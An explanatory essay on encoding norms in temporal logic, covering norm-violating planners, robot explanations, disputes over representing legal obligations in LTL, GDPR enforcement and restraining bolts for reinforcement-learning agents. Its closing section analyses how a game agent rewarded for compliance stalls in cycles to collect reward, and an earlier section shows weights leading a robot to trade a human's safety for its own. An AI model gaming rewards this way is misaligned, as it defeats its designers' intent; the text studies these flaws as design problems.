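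Unlike a plain formula, this measure can distinguish between small and large violations. The deadline formula ¬noon U returned is false whether a borrower returns the car one hour late or two. If each step lasts a minute and "noon" holds at every step from twelve o'clock on, the measure deletes 60 steps for a car returned at one and 120 for a car returned at two. But if "noon" holds only at the twelve o'clock step, deleting that one step is enough in both cases. The labelling function therefore determines whether longer delays count as larger violations.

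Suspending a norm does not help when it requires something that has become impossible. If the norm is F disinfected and the only dispenser has broken for good, suspension leaves the norm's automaton in the waiting state, which is not accepting. The robot can't reach any accepting end component, so the planner again has no basis for preferring one policy to another. The vacuum cleaner avoids this problem because its norms about cleaning, damage and injury have automata that can stay in an accepting state during a permanent suspension, and its norm about interrupting requires only that the human stop talking at some point.

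### Planning and hindsight

The product MDP pairs each state of the rooms with one automaton state per norm. With four norms, each ordinary action comes in 2⁴ = 16 versions, one for every combination of "keep" and "suspend". A dummy state before the start lets the robot suspend norms that the initial state already violates.

As with a single rule, the planner looks for accepting maximal end components. Within each one, it uses value iteration to compute the lowest expected violation cost. It starts with an estimate for every state and repeatedly replaces each estimate with the cost of the best available action plus γ times the expected estimate for the next state, until the estimates converge.

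The behaviour that violates the norms least may leave out a state that the automaton has to visit infinitely often. An occasional random action prevents this but causes some unnecessary violations. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz kept only the actions that minimised violations and searched again for end components among what remained, which was enough in every domain they tried.

The planner then runs value iteration on the whole product. States in accepting components start with the costs just computed. All others start with the cost of suspending every norm forever, which for the four weights is 40,206/0.01, or about 4 million. States that cannot reach an accepting component keep this estimate, so the robot avoids them. This gives a set of best actions for each state. A designer can use another goal or reward to choose among these actions, but never to override the norms.

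The robot has to choose between "keep" and "suspend" before it knows the result of its action. If it keeps the injury norm and the human then happens to walk onto the glass, the automaton would move to "violated" and stay there, and the norm would no longer influence the robot's conduct. To prevent this, the robot reconsiders its past choices after every step. Given what actually happened, it works out which automaton states it could be in if it had kept or suspended the norms differently, and the lowest past cost of each. It then adopts the combination with the lowest sum of past and expected future cost. Here, it treats the injury norm as suspended at the moment of the injury, accepts a cost of 40,000 and goes on protecting the human.

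This kind of hindsight makes the norms violable, meaning that they remain in force after a violation. It doesn't create new duties, so if the robot ought to fetch help for an injured human, the designer has to add a norm for that.

### Four scenarios

In the simplest scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot satisfy because the human makes messes and the battery runs down. If the robot vacuumed until the battery was empty, it would never clean again and would have to suspend the norm permanently. It therefore vacuums for as long as it can, moving between the rooms, and suspends the norm while it recharges.

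The next scenario adds the norm against damage and puts a puddle in the robot's room. Vacuuming water takes two units of health per step, but the puddle evaporates within three steps. Waiting costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701,

and vacuuming costs at least 200 for one step of damage. The robot waits. If the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it goes there to clean.

Broken glass does not evaporate, and it injures the human each time they enter the room. In this scenario the robot cannot warn them. Leaving the glass for a single step costs at least

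1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001,

whereas vacuuming it up costs 200. The robot vacuums and accepts the damage. The sum of 5,001 counts an injury only if it happens, as the robot does in hindsight. When it plans, it has to decide about the injury norm before the human moves, and suspending the norm as a precaution costs the full 40,000. Vacuuming is far cheaper by either count.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone in the other room. All four norms apply. The human stays in the room during the call and makes no new messes. Reaching them takes one step, after which they are still talking with a probability of 0.8. Once the human knows about the glass, the robot can leave it on the floor forever. Interrupting the call and leaving the glass costs

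5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96.

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts. It does not wait for the call to end because the penalty for interrupting is small and the human might walk off before the robot has spoken. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury carries an expected penalty of 40.

Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the behaviour in all four scenarios as reasonable. The scenarios show that the planner works, but they are weak evidence about the weights, because most of the margins are so wide that very different weights would produce the same behaviour. The exception is the phone call, where the two costs differ only by a factor of two.

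### Discounting wrongs

Almost all of the 103.96 comes from the permanently dirty floor, and the 100 for that floor depends on the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not vary it, but their formula makes it easy to see what would happen. With γ = 0.995 instead of 0.99, interrupting and leaving the glass costs

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98.

At a discount factor of 0.998, leaving the glass carries a penalty of about 504. The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, because the damage occurs at once. The robot now ought to vacuum up the glass, even though this damages it. The switch happens at a discount factor of about 0.9949.

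Both calculations use the same glass, phone call and four weights, but the change in discount factor makes a violation that lasts forever count as much as 200 undiscounted steps instead of 100. The discount factor, like the weights, therefore affects which violation counts as worse. A designer who picks 0.99 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a floor covered in glass forever is less bad than one step of damage to a vacuum cleaner.

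Discounting also affects the most serious norm. With γ = 0.99, the weight of an injury to a human 528 steps from now falls from 40,000 to 40,000 × 0.99⁵²⁸, or about 198. This is less than the weight of damage to the robot now, so the robot would protect itself if it had to choose between the two.

Philosophers have debated discounting mostly in the context of public policy, where the delays are decades instead of minutes. Parfit (1981) rejected giving future effects less weight simply because they lie in the future: "A mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral." Caney (2008) examined five arguments for discounting the human rights that climate change threatens and concluded that none succeeds. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers largely agree that timing alone should not reduce the weight of a benefit or a harm. Mogensen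 suggests that this agreement may neglect agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own relation to those affected, but also discusses Parfit's objection that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. That objection applies to harms such as an injury from broken glass.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the chance that the situation continues, because a value of 0.99 gives the same expected sums as a 1 per cent chance, at each step, that the whole situation ends. On this reading, later injuries get less weight because they are less likely to occur, not because they matter less. But 0.99 is then a factual claim about these two rooms, and a designer would have to defend it as one. If the future is uncertain because somebody may sweep up the glass, that possibility belongs in the transition probabilities, where it affects the glass but not the other norms.

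Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future violations to keep the sum over an infinite run finite, but they call the validity of doing so "debatable". One alternative they consider is a fixed horizon, after which nothing counts, but this is similarly short-sighted. In the phone scenario, the verdict would depend on the horizon instead of the discount factor, and would change at around 200 steps. The other alternative, the average cost per step, has the opposite fault, because temporary violations do not affect an average over infinitely many steps. A robot that minimized the average would vacuum up the glass, since a permanently dirty floor raises the average and one episode of damage does not. It would also be indifferent to injuring the human once. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave finding a hybrid to future work.

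### The weights and other limits

The planner multiplies penalties by probabilities, so with weights of 40,000 for harm to a human and 200 for damage to itself, the robot will accept up to a 0.5 per cent risk to a human on a single occasion to avoid being damaged. Someone who thinks that protecting a robot never justifies any risk to a person needs a strict ranking of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz mention as an alternative. The weights apply at each step, so the total penalty also depends on how long the labelling function keeps a violation true. The robot's health never recovers, but the scenarios penalise damage only at the step when it occurs. If "robotDamaged" remained true afterwards, the penalty for the same damage would be 20,000 instead of 200.

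Designers have to supply both the formulas and the weights, although Kasenberg has also worked on learning them from observed behaviour. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), which adds the agent's beliefs, still counts weighted violations and leaves the designer to choose weights that reflect the desired priorities. However, its agent judges each option by its worst case, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot compares the expected weight of violations. In one of the paper's examples, the agent does not know whether moving right would violate a norm of weight 2, but staying put would certainly violate a norm of weight 1. The agent stays put. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot would move right if the probability of the more serious violation were below one half.

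Their planner also assumes that the robot knows all the transition probabilities, such as the human's 0.125 chance of changing rooms. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, because each additional norm doubles the number of actions and multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Even twenty norms, which is few for a robot that lives with people, would multiply both numbers by up to about a million if each norm had a two-state automaton. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest heuristics that pick out the norms likely to be relevant in a given situation.

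Finally, the robot follows its norms but cannot reason about them. Its formulas contain no "ought", so it cannot derive one duty from another. This lack of inference prevents normative explosion, but it is also why Kasenberg regards LTL as insufficient for complex reasoning about duties and proposes temporal deontic logics as a possible extension.

### Answering "why" questions

Explicit norms have an advantage that a numerical reward lacks, which is that a robot can cite them. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, built a planner that answers questions about its conduct in English. The question itself becomes an LTL formula ψ. If the human asks "Why ψ?", the program proceeds in three stages:

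1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If it is not, the question rests on a mistake, and the robot corrects it.
2. It checks whether the robot could have made ψ false. If not, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible.
3. Otherwise it adds ¬ψ to the robot's norms with the highest priority and plans again. This produces the best course of action in which ψ is false, and the robot compares the violations in that course with its own.

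The test case is a robot that goes shopping for its owner. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot has enough money for only one of them. One norm requires it to leave with as many of the items as possible. A norm with higher priority forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought:

G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought).

The robot buys the glasses and leaves. The human asks, "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" The robot answers that it could have, but "that would have violated more important rules". When the human asks how it would have done it, the robot describes picking up both items, paying for the watch and walking out. The human asks which rules that would have broken, and the robot replies that it would have left with glasses it had not bought. When the human asks why that would have been worse, the robot says that taking the glasses without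 paying is worse than leaving without the watch.

The program can also support such an answer with the smallest set of time-stamped facts that proves the violation. For the imagined theft, these facts are that, at step 3, the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and has not bought them.

The method can also reveal when a choice has no moral reason behind it. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues), the human asks the same robot why it bought the glasses. It replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and describes how it could have bought the watch instead. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents another program, which lets users add or remove norms in ordinary English and ask how a change would affect the outcome.

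The shopping robot can give such simple answers because it measures violations differently from the vacuum cleaner. Each norm is either satisfied or violated over the whole course of events, without counting or discounting steps, except that the shoplifting norm counts once for each stolen item. Norms have priorities as well as weights, and no number of violations at a lower priority can outweigh one at a higher priority. The robot's answers therefore don't depend on a discount factor γ, which would be awkward to explain. A complete explanation of why the vacuum cleaner left glass on the floor would have to mention that γ was 0.99, because with the same norms and weights, a γ of 0.995 would have justified the opposite.

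Under an all-or-nothing measure, the first mess would permanently violate "keep all rooms clean", and the vacuum cleaner would have no reason to clean again. Counting steps gives it a reason to limit the damage, but for an endless task the count needs a discount factor or something else that keeps the total finite.

To test whether the answers help people, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people recruited online. Some read the full dialogues. Others read short replies that mentioned "more important rules" without naming them, or replies that inserted the formulas into English sentences almost word for word. Readers of the full dialogues gave higher ratings for understanding what the robot was trying to say and how it makes decisions. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than readers of the near-literal formulas did, but the difference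 from the short replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot would do next. Kasenberg and colleagues caution that all the versions relied on the same algorithm, so the results mainly support the way the answers were worded.

Unlike the planning, the explanations require a deterministic environment, in which every action has exactly one result, because the robot compares what it did with a single alternative course of events. The shop is deterministic, but the two rooms are not, because the human moves at random. A vacuum cleaner that interrupted a phone call would have to justify its choice in terms of what might have happened. Kasenberg and colleagues consider it unclear how best to do that, especially when a robot chose well but bad luck still led to a serious violation.

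## A privacy law that temporal logic gets wrong

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner only has to identify which courses of events keep a norm, so it doesn't need a formula that means "ought". In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that researchers had neglected the prior question of whether LTL can represent obligations and prohibitions at all. By then many of them were using it to check software agents and business processes against legal rules, perhaps because it had worked well for verifying industrial systems. Governatori invented a short privacy act to show what could go wrong.

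### The act

The act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

No information is both personal and medical under the act's definitions. Governatori based the act on the Australian Privacy Principles, which contain sections with the same logical structure.

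Section 2 works like a contrary-to-duty obligation, but destroying the data also compensates legally for the illegal collection, an effect that such duties often lack. The law therefore accepts the outcome, although it would have been better not to collect the data at all.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information but does not permit it, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The exception in section 3 therefore does not apply, and the company broke the law when it collected the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed without hesitation.

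### Governatori's translation

Governatori translates prohibitions with G, so "nobody may collect personal information" becomes G ¬personal. Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", and the negation of G ¬personal is F personal. Permission to collect the information therefore becomes the statement that someone eventually collects it.

Two problems appear at once. With a court order, G ¬personal and F personal contradict each other, so Governatori adds "if there is no order" to the prohibition. The duty that follows a violation is harder. Its condition would be G ¬personal ∧ personal, "collection is forbidden and happens", which can never be true, because G ¬personal already implies that nobody is collecting anything now. Governatori therefore defines a new operator. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later.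 The act then becomes four formulas:

- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

The company never has a court order. It collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. At step 1, the formulas come out as follows:

- N1 is true, because ¬personal fails at step 1 and "destroyed" holds at step 2.
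- N2 is true, because there is no order.
- N3 is true, because the company collects personal information, which makes G ¬personal false. An implication with a false condition is true whatever follows the arrow.
- N4 is true, because the company collects both kinds of information.

All four are true at every other step too, so the company counts as compliant. The main fault is in N3, which should mean that anyone forbidden to collect personal information is also forbidden to collect medical information. It actually means that if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information. Because the company breaks the ban on collecting personal information, N3 doesn't stop it from collecting medical information.

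The same formulas give wrong results in other cases that Governatori does not discuss. In this table, the court order is either in force or absent for the whole trace, and the last column gives the result at the start of the trace.

| Court order | What the company does | Under the act | N1–N4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | collects nothing | compliant | violated |
| yes | collects personal information only | compliant | violated |
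| yes | collects both kinds | compliant | satisfied |
| no | collects nothing | compliant | satisfied |
| no | collects personal information, destroys it | excused | violated |
| no | collects personal information, keeps it | violation | violated |
| no | collects medical information only | violation | violated |
| no | collects both, destroys the personal information | violation | satisfied |

Half of the eight results are wrong. N2 turns a court order into a command to collect, and N4 requires a company that has collected personal information to collect medical information too.

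Governatori agrees that F is a strange translation of "permitted", but argues that it is the natural one if G expresses prohibitions and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. Otherwise, he argues, LTL cannot express permissions, and so cannot represent most real laws.

### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answered that the example only discredits the translation. They do not look for a formula that means "permitted". Instead, they write three formulas that sort all possible traces into three groups:

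- Fully compliant: G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G ((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G (¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of them. The company's trace satisfies the third, because it contains a step with medical information and no order. The other seven rows of the table are also correct. The new operator is unnecessary, since φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to G φ ∨ F (¬φ ∧ F ψ).

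Alechina and colleagues concede in a footnote that they kept two of Governatori's simplifications. The act excuses only those who destroy the information before accessing it, but F destroyed is also true if the company reads the files for ten years and then destroys them. Alechina and colleagues suggest ¬read U destroyed instead. A real law would also set a time limit, because F destroyed, like the shopping duty, can't be breached at any particular moment.

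Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply and conceded that only one particular formalisation fails. Someone could work out all the lawful courses of events and then write formulas that fit them, but Governatori objected that this is useless because people have to do the legal reasoning before they can use LTL.

An amendment to the act shows how far this objection holds. Section 3 refers to the permission to collect personal information, but the three formulas mention only the court order, because Alechina and colleagues worked out that an order is the only source of that permission. Suppose that parliament amends section 1 so that written consent is enough. Consent would then make it lawful to collect medical information too, without any change to section 3. In the formulas, someone would have to replace "order" with "order ∨ consent" everywhere, including the clauses about medical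 information. Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can describe the lawful traces, but the description does not preserve section 3's dependence on section 1.

### Why no formula means "ought"

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two claims in this dispute by distinguishing explicit from implicit representations of norms. They prove that an explicit representation, an LTL formula that means "p is obligatory when q", is impossible. An implicit representation is a compliance specification, which only describes obedience.

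Suppose a formula φ means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation then means "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and ¬φ must be true of every trace. But some trace complies with the obligation, so both φ and ¬φ would be true of that trace, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that truth has to match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. A critic could reject that assumption, but a simpler example leads to the same conclusion. Two towns could have identical histories in which everyone locks their doors at night, even though only one town requires it. Any LTL formula about nights and locks has the same truth value in both towns, but "people ought to lock their doors" is true in only one. A designer could add "required" to the atomic facts, but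 LTL would treat it like any other fact, and something outside the logic would have to determine when it holds.

Permissions are also difficult because they concern alternatives. A driver who may turn right on red has that permission even while waiting, but whether an LTL formula is true depends only on what the driver actually does. Some temporal logics, such as CTL*, also cover what could happen. CTL* has an operator for "on some possible continuation", and Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in their survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), show that it can express the existence of a choice. But an act can be possible without being permitted, so the company's ability to collect the medical information does not show that it had permission.

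These arguments do not refute the implicit representation, which researchers now largely use. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) assumes that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation. It gives each obligation a violation specification and each permission a separate formula that describes when the agent is exempt.

### The duty that disappears

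Contrary-to-duty obligations are a problem even for implicit representations. The standard example is Forrester's "gentle murder" from 1984: you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Joining the two compliance specifications gives

G ¬kill ∧ G (kill → gentle).

If the first part is true, nobody kills at any step, so "kill → gentle" is true at every step and the second part is also true. The formula is therefore equivalent to G ¬kill, and the second norm has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the same is true of every contrary-to-duty obligation if the specification demands full compliance.

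A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula therefore ignores the second norm. After a killing, it ranks gentle and brutal policies equally, just as the robot with the broken dispenser had no reason to stay out of the ward. This happens even though the designer here, unlike the robot's, wrote a rule for the situation.

Neufeld and colleagues also consider weak compliance, which tolerates a violation if the agent then fulfils the duty it triggers. The violated norm usually becomes redundant under this definition. For killing, this leaves only G (kill → gentle), under which a gentle murderer and someone who never kills are equally compliant.

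| Trace | G ¬kill ∧ G (kill → gentle) | G (kill → gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| nobody kills | true | true |
| a gentle killing | false | true |
| a brutal killing | false | false |

The norms distinguish three grades of conduct, but a formula has only two truth values, so any single formula must treat two of the grades alike. Weak compliance may be good enough for the privacy act, since section 2 excuses the offender, but it is not good enough for murder. One remedy is to give each violation its own penalty, as *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) does. Another is to use a logic with an explicit "ought".

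However, an "ought" operator is not enough by itself. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) mentions Chisholm's paradox among the known defects of standard deontic logic. Chisholm's 1963 example has four sentences. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

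Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. If the third sentence is read as "it ought to be the case that, if he does not go, he does not tell them", it follows from the first, just as G (kill → gentle) follows from G ¬kill. If it is read as "if he does not go, it ought to be the case that he does not tell them", then he ought not to tell them, because he is not going. But he also ought to tell them, because he ought to go and it ought to be the case that he tells them if he goes. The logic does not allow both obligations. Reading the second sentence the same way, as "if he goes, it ought to be the case that he tells them", avoids the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from the fact that he does not go.

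Governatori's privacy act is also a problem for standard deontic logic. A situation with a compensated violation still counts as legal. If a logic defines an action as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal situation, then the compensated violation is permitted.

### Generating the formulas automatically

Governatori objected that people have to do the legal reasoning before they can write the formulas. Neufeld and colleagues have a program do this reasoning. The designer states the norms in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule applies unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. This logic has explicit permissions, priorities and constitutive norms, and a theorem prover can derive what is obligatory in a given situation.

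For every possible set of atomic facts, the algorithm uses the theorem prover to determine what is obligatory if exactly those facts hold. If something is obligatory but not the case, the algorithm marks the set as bad. The resulting LTL formula requires the agent to avoid all bad sets forever. With the facts "night" and "locked" and the norm that the door ought to be locked at night, only one of the four sets is bad, the one with "night" but not "locked". The formula is G ¬(night ∧ ¬locked), which is equivalent to G (night → locked). The general formula in the paper lists only the facts that hold in a bad set. Here that would give G ¬night, which forbids night altogether, so an implementation also has to list the facts that are absent.

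If a law changes, the designer edits one rule and runs the algorithm again. Neufeld and colleagues tested the algorithm on norms for a merchant in a computer game who gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The merchant ought to be environmentally friendly, and both cutting wood from a tree and picking it up count as deforestation. As an exception, a merchant who carries no wood may pick some up, and a merchant who may pick up wood may also cut it. The last rule makes one permission depend on another, as section 3 of the privacy act does. The algorithm produced formulas that let the merchant take wood from only one tree, as intended.

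The number of sets doubles with each additional fact. The merchant game has 29 facts, so there are about 537 million sets, but the program has to go through them only once, before training.

A more basic difficulty is that the labels in an MDP describe states, not actions. Neufeld and colleagues therefore describe an action by what holds before and after it. Cutting wood, for example, is a step from a place with a tree to a place with loose wood. But a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood already lies on the ground fits the same description. The formula against cutting a second tree would therefore also forbid a merchant carrying wood from taking that walk.

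The method cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In another version of the game, the merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas, where there are bandits, but once in one ought to negotiate by handing over the goods. The algorithm returns a formula equivalent to "never enter a dangerous area". Since every route to the market leads through one, the merchant cannot leave home. If the designer deletes the first norm, the most profitable route leads through both dangerous areas, including the one the merchant could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues obtained the desired behaviour only with an older system, which runs the theorem prover during the game and filters the merchant's options at every step. They had not yet built the LTL formulas into a learning agent, so they picked the best permitted routes by hand. Their results show what the formulas allow, but not how well an agent would learn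 to follow them.

### The GDPR in a richer logic

Governatori's act has three sections. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has 99 articles, and Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), formalised a core set of its provisions. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which can quantify over people and pieces of data, measure time in days and refer to the past. In this logic, "any use of personal data requires earlier consent" becomes

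G ∀ app, data, user, purpose (uses(app, data, user, purpose) → ONCE consent(user, app, purpose)),

where ONCE means "now or at some earlier time". Their actual formula is stricter, because people can withdraw consent. It describes a violation, which occurs when an application uses someone's data without consent that is still valid and without having claimed another legal ground. Consent and legal grounds are permissions, and they appear here as exceptions within a violation specification. Other formulas cover the rights to access, correct and erase data, to restrict their use and to object to it.

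A program called an enforcer checks every event against the formulas, blocks forbidden uses and triggers required erasures. Hublet and colleagues ran it with three web applications: a microblog, a conference manager and a health record system. Responses took less than 75 milliseconds, except in stress tests with very long pages. The enforcer prevents violations, so contrary-to-duty obligations never come into force. Prevention is possible because the software controls the relevant actions, whereas a vacuum cleaner cannot control where a human walks.

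The formulas leave out some of the law. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" and within a month at most. Hublet and colleagues give one formula for immediate erasure and another for erasure after any chosen number of days up to 30, but do not specify how much delay is "undue". If an application claims a legal ground for using data, the system records the claim but cannot check whether it is valid. Hublet and colleagues also consider it generally impossible to monitor whether organisations collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. By their count, 66 per cent of the violations listed on a website that tracks GDPR fines involve articles that their system at least partly addresses. They call this a rough estimate of the most that their approach could cover.

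Even a provision that temporal logic can express may be formalised incorrectly. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) converted 966 formulas from DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR at the time, into metric first-order temporal logic. One of them concerned Article 7(1), which requires organisations that rely on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In the DAPRECO version, this duty applied only if the person gave consent at the moment the organisation processed the data. If someone consented on Monday and the organisation processed their data on Tuesday, the duty did not apply. Legal experts had approved this version, but Hublet and colleagues corrected it by putting the operator ONCE in front of the consent, so that earlier consent also counts. They then used a program to confirm that an enforcer could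 apply the corrected formula by blocking any processing for which the organisation cannot demonstrate consent.

They attribute the oversight to the original notation, which made time hard to read, and to the lack of documented meanings for the atomic facts. They list ten requirements for a usable specification. A program can check only one, that the policy is enforceable. Six need a legal expert, including the requirement that the formulas capture an acceptable interpretation of the law. No legal expert took part in their case study, so nobody with legal training has confirmed their corrections.

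Other projects divide the work between formal rules and human judgement in a similar way. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) automates reasoning about whether a use of data is lawful, but experts still have to determine the purpose of that use and interpret vague terms. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models translate GDPR articles into rules with conditions and exceptions. The models did well where the law has an explicit trigger, but failed on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that one violates by doing nothing. Most of these failures were not errors of logic, since a rule can be consistent and run without error, yet treat a procedural safeguard as a condition that cancels the right it should protect.

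## A merchant who learns from penalties for violations

Several formulas with separate penalties can preserve a contrary-to-duty obligation, which a single formula cannot do. Neufeld and colleagues showed this in 2024 by letting the merchant from their computer game learn by trial and error. The merchant has no model of the environment, so it cannot plan ahead as Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner does. The technique adapts the restraining bolt from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019).

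### The restraining bolt

In the Star Wars films, owners limit what a droid does by attaching a device called a restraining bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues' version adds rewards to the agent's own and gives it some extra information to base its decisions on, without changing its learning program.

Their example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot senses its own location and those of the people and items, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The host wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Following this rule depends on each guest's identity, age and what they have already received. The robot senses none of this, so the bolt has its own sensors.

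Formally, a restraining bolt consists of a labelling function for the authority's features and a list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₙ, rₙ), each an LTLf formula and its reward. Because LTLf concerns finite traces, each formula has a simple automaton that is in a final state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. After every step, the agent receives rᵢ for each φᵢ that the trace so far satisfies.

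The bolt also passes on the current states of the automata, though not the facts behind them. The agent learns on an extended MDP whose states have the form (q₁, …, qₙ, s), where s is the agent's own state and qᵢ is the state of the i-th automaton. The reward for doing a is

R′(q₁, …, qₙ, s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ,

where the sum covers every i whose automaton moves into a final state.

An optimal policy for the extended MDP is also optimal for the original problem, in which rewards depend on whole histories. The history determines the automaton states, so a policy for the extended MDP also determines what the agent does after every history, and it earns the same rewards in the original problem. Every policy that uses the history also has a counterpart in the extended MDP with the same rewards. An MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state,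 so the agent can use a standard learning algorithm.

This argument works if the agent sees all the relevant facts. De Giacomo and colleagues extend it to an agent that doesn't see the authority's features, but their proof needs an unstated assumption. They correctly argue that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the facts at the next step, but those facts can depend on hidden ones. If the guests change seats, the person at a table may be an adult on one occasion and a child on another, while the robot's state and the automaton states are the same. The value of bringing wine then depends on something the robot cannot see, so the extended process is no longer an MDP. In the simulated party, two guests sat in fixed places, so the seat determined the guest's identity and age. The robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute of simulation.

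De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will obey its restraining bolt, even after training, because the authority can write any formula, including one the agent cannot satisfy.

Neufeld and colleagues changed the construction in one way, by letting the automata read the agent's latest action as well as facts about its state. In their earlier work, a ban on cutting wood also ruled out some harmless walks. This no longer happens, because a formula can now mention the act of cutting.

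### Why rewarding compliance fails

The obvious way to use a bolt for norms, rewarding the agent for satisfying a compliance specification, lets the agent earn more by taking longer. For a ban on cutting wood, the specification is G (at_tree → ¬extract). This formula is true of every trace in which the merchant has not yet cut any wood, even one in which it has never been near a tree, so the merchant earns the reward at every step.

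Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a small map. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack, and the way to the market leads past a rock and a tree. Collecting ore or wood earns 50 points, and each item unloaded at the market earns another 100. The merchant can fight its way out of the dangerous area or try to escape, which never works. After 15 failed attempts it loses 50 points and the game ends. If r is the reward for compliance, three policies have the following values:

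| Policy | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Obey: collect and sell only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: collect and sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: try to escape until the game ends | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

Obeying is better than disobeying if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, which simplifies to r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be above 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling if the five additional rewards for stalling are worth less than what the merchant gives up:

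r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵.

This requires r to be below 59.99, so no reward meets both conditions. In Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, agents with rewards for compliance did get stuck in cycles.

The figure of 103.14 depends on taking only one step's reward away from the disobedient merchant, which fits an automaton that restarts after a violation. The ordinary automaton for this formula never leaves its "violated" state, so the merchant would also lose the reward at every later step. In that case r would only have to exceed 22.0, and a reward of 40 would seem to solve the problem.

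It does not, because the merchant can waste some time and then obey. If obeying at once is worth V, making one futile escape attempt first is worth r + 0.9V, which is more than V if r is above 0.1V. For the obedient merchant, this holds for every r above 21.6, assuming failed attempts incur no penalty before the fifteenth. A reward large enough to keep the merchant from cutting wood is therefore also large enough to make it delay obeying, whichever automaton the designer uses. With the ordinary automaton the margin is very small, and another map could leave room for a suitable reward.

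A smaller discount factor would also help. With γ = 0.5, any reward between 52 and 6,000 works on this map. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task.

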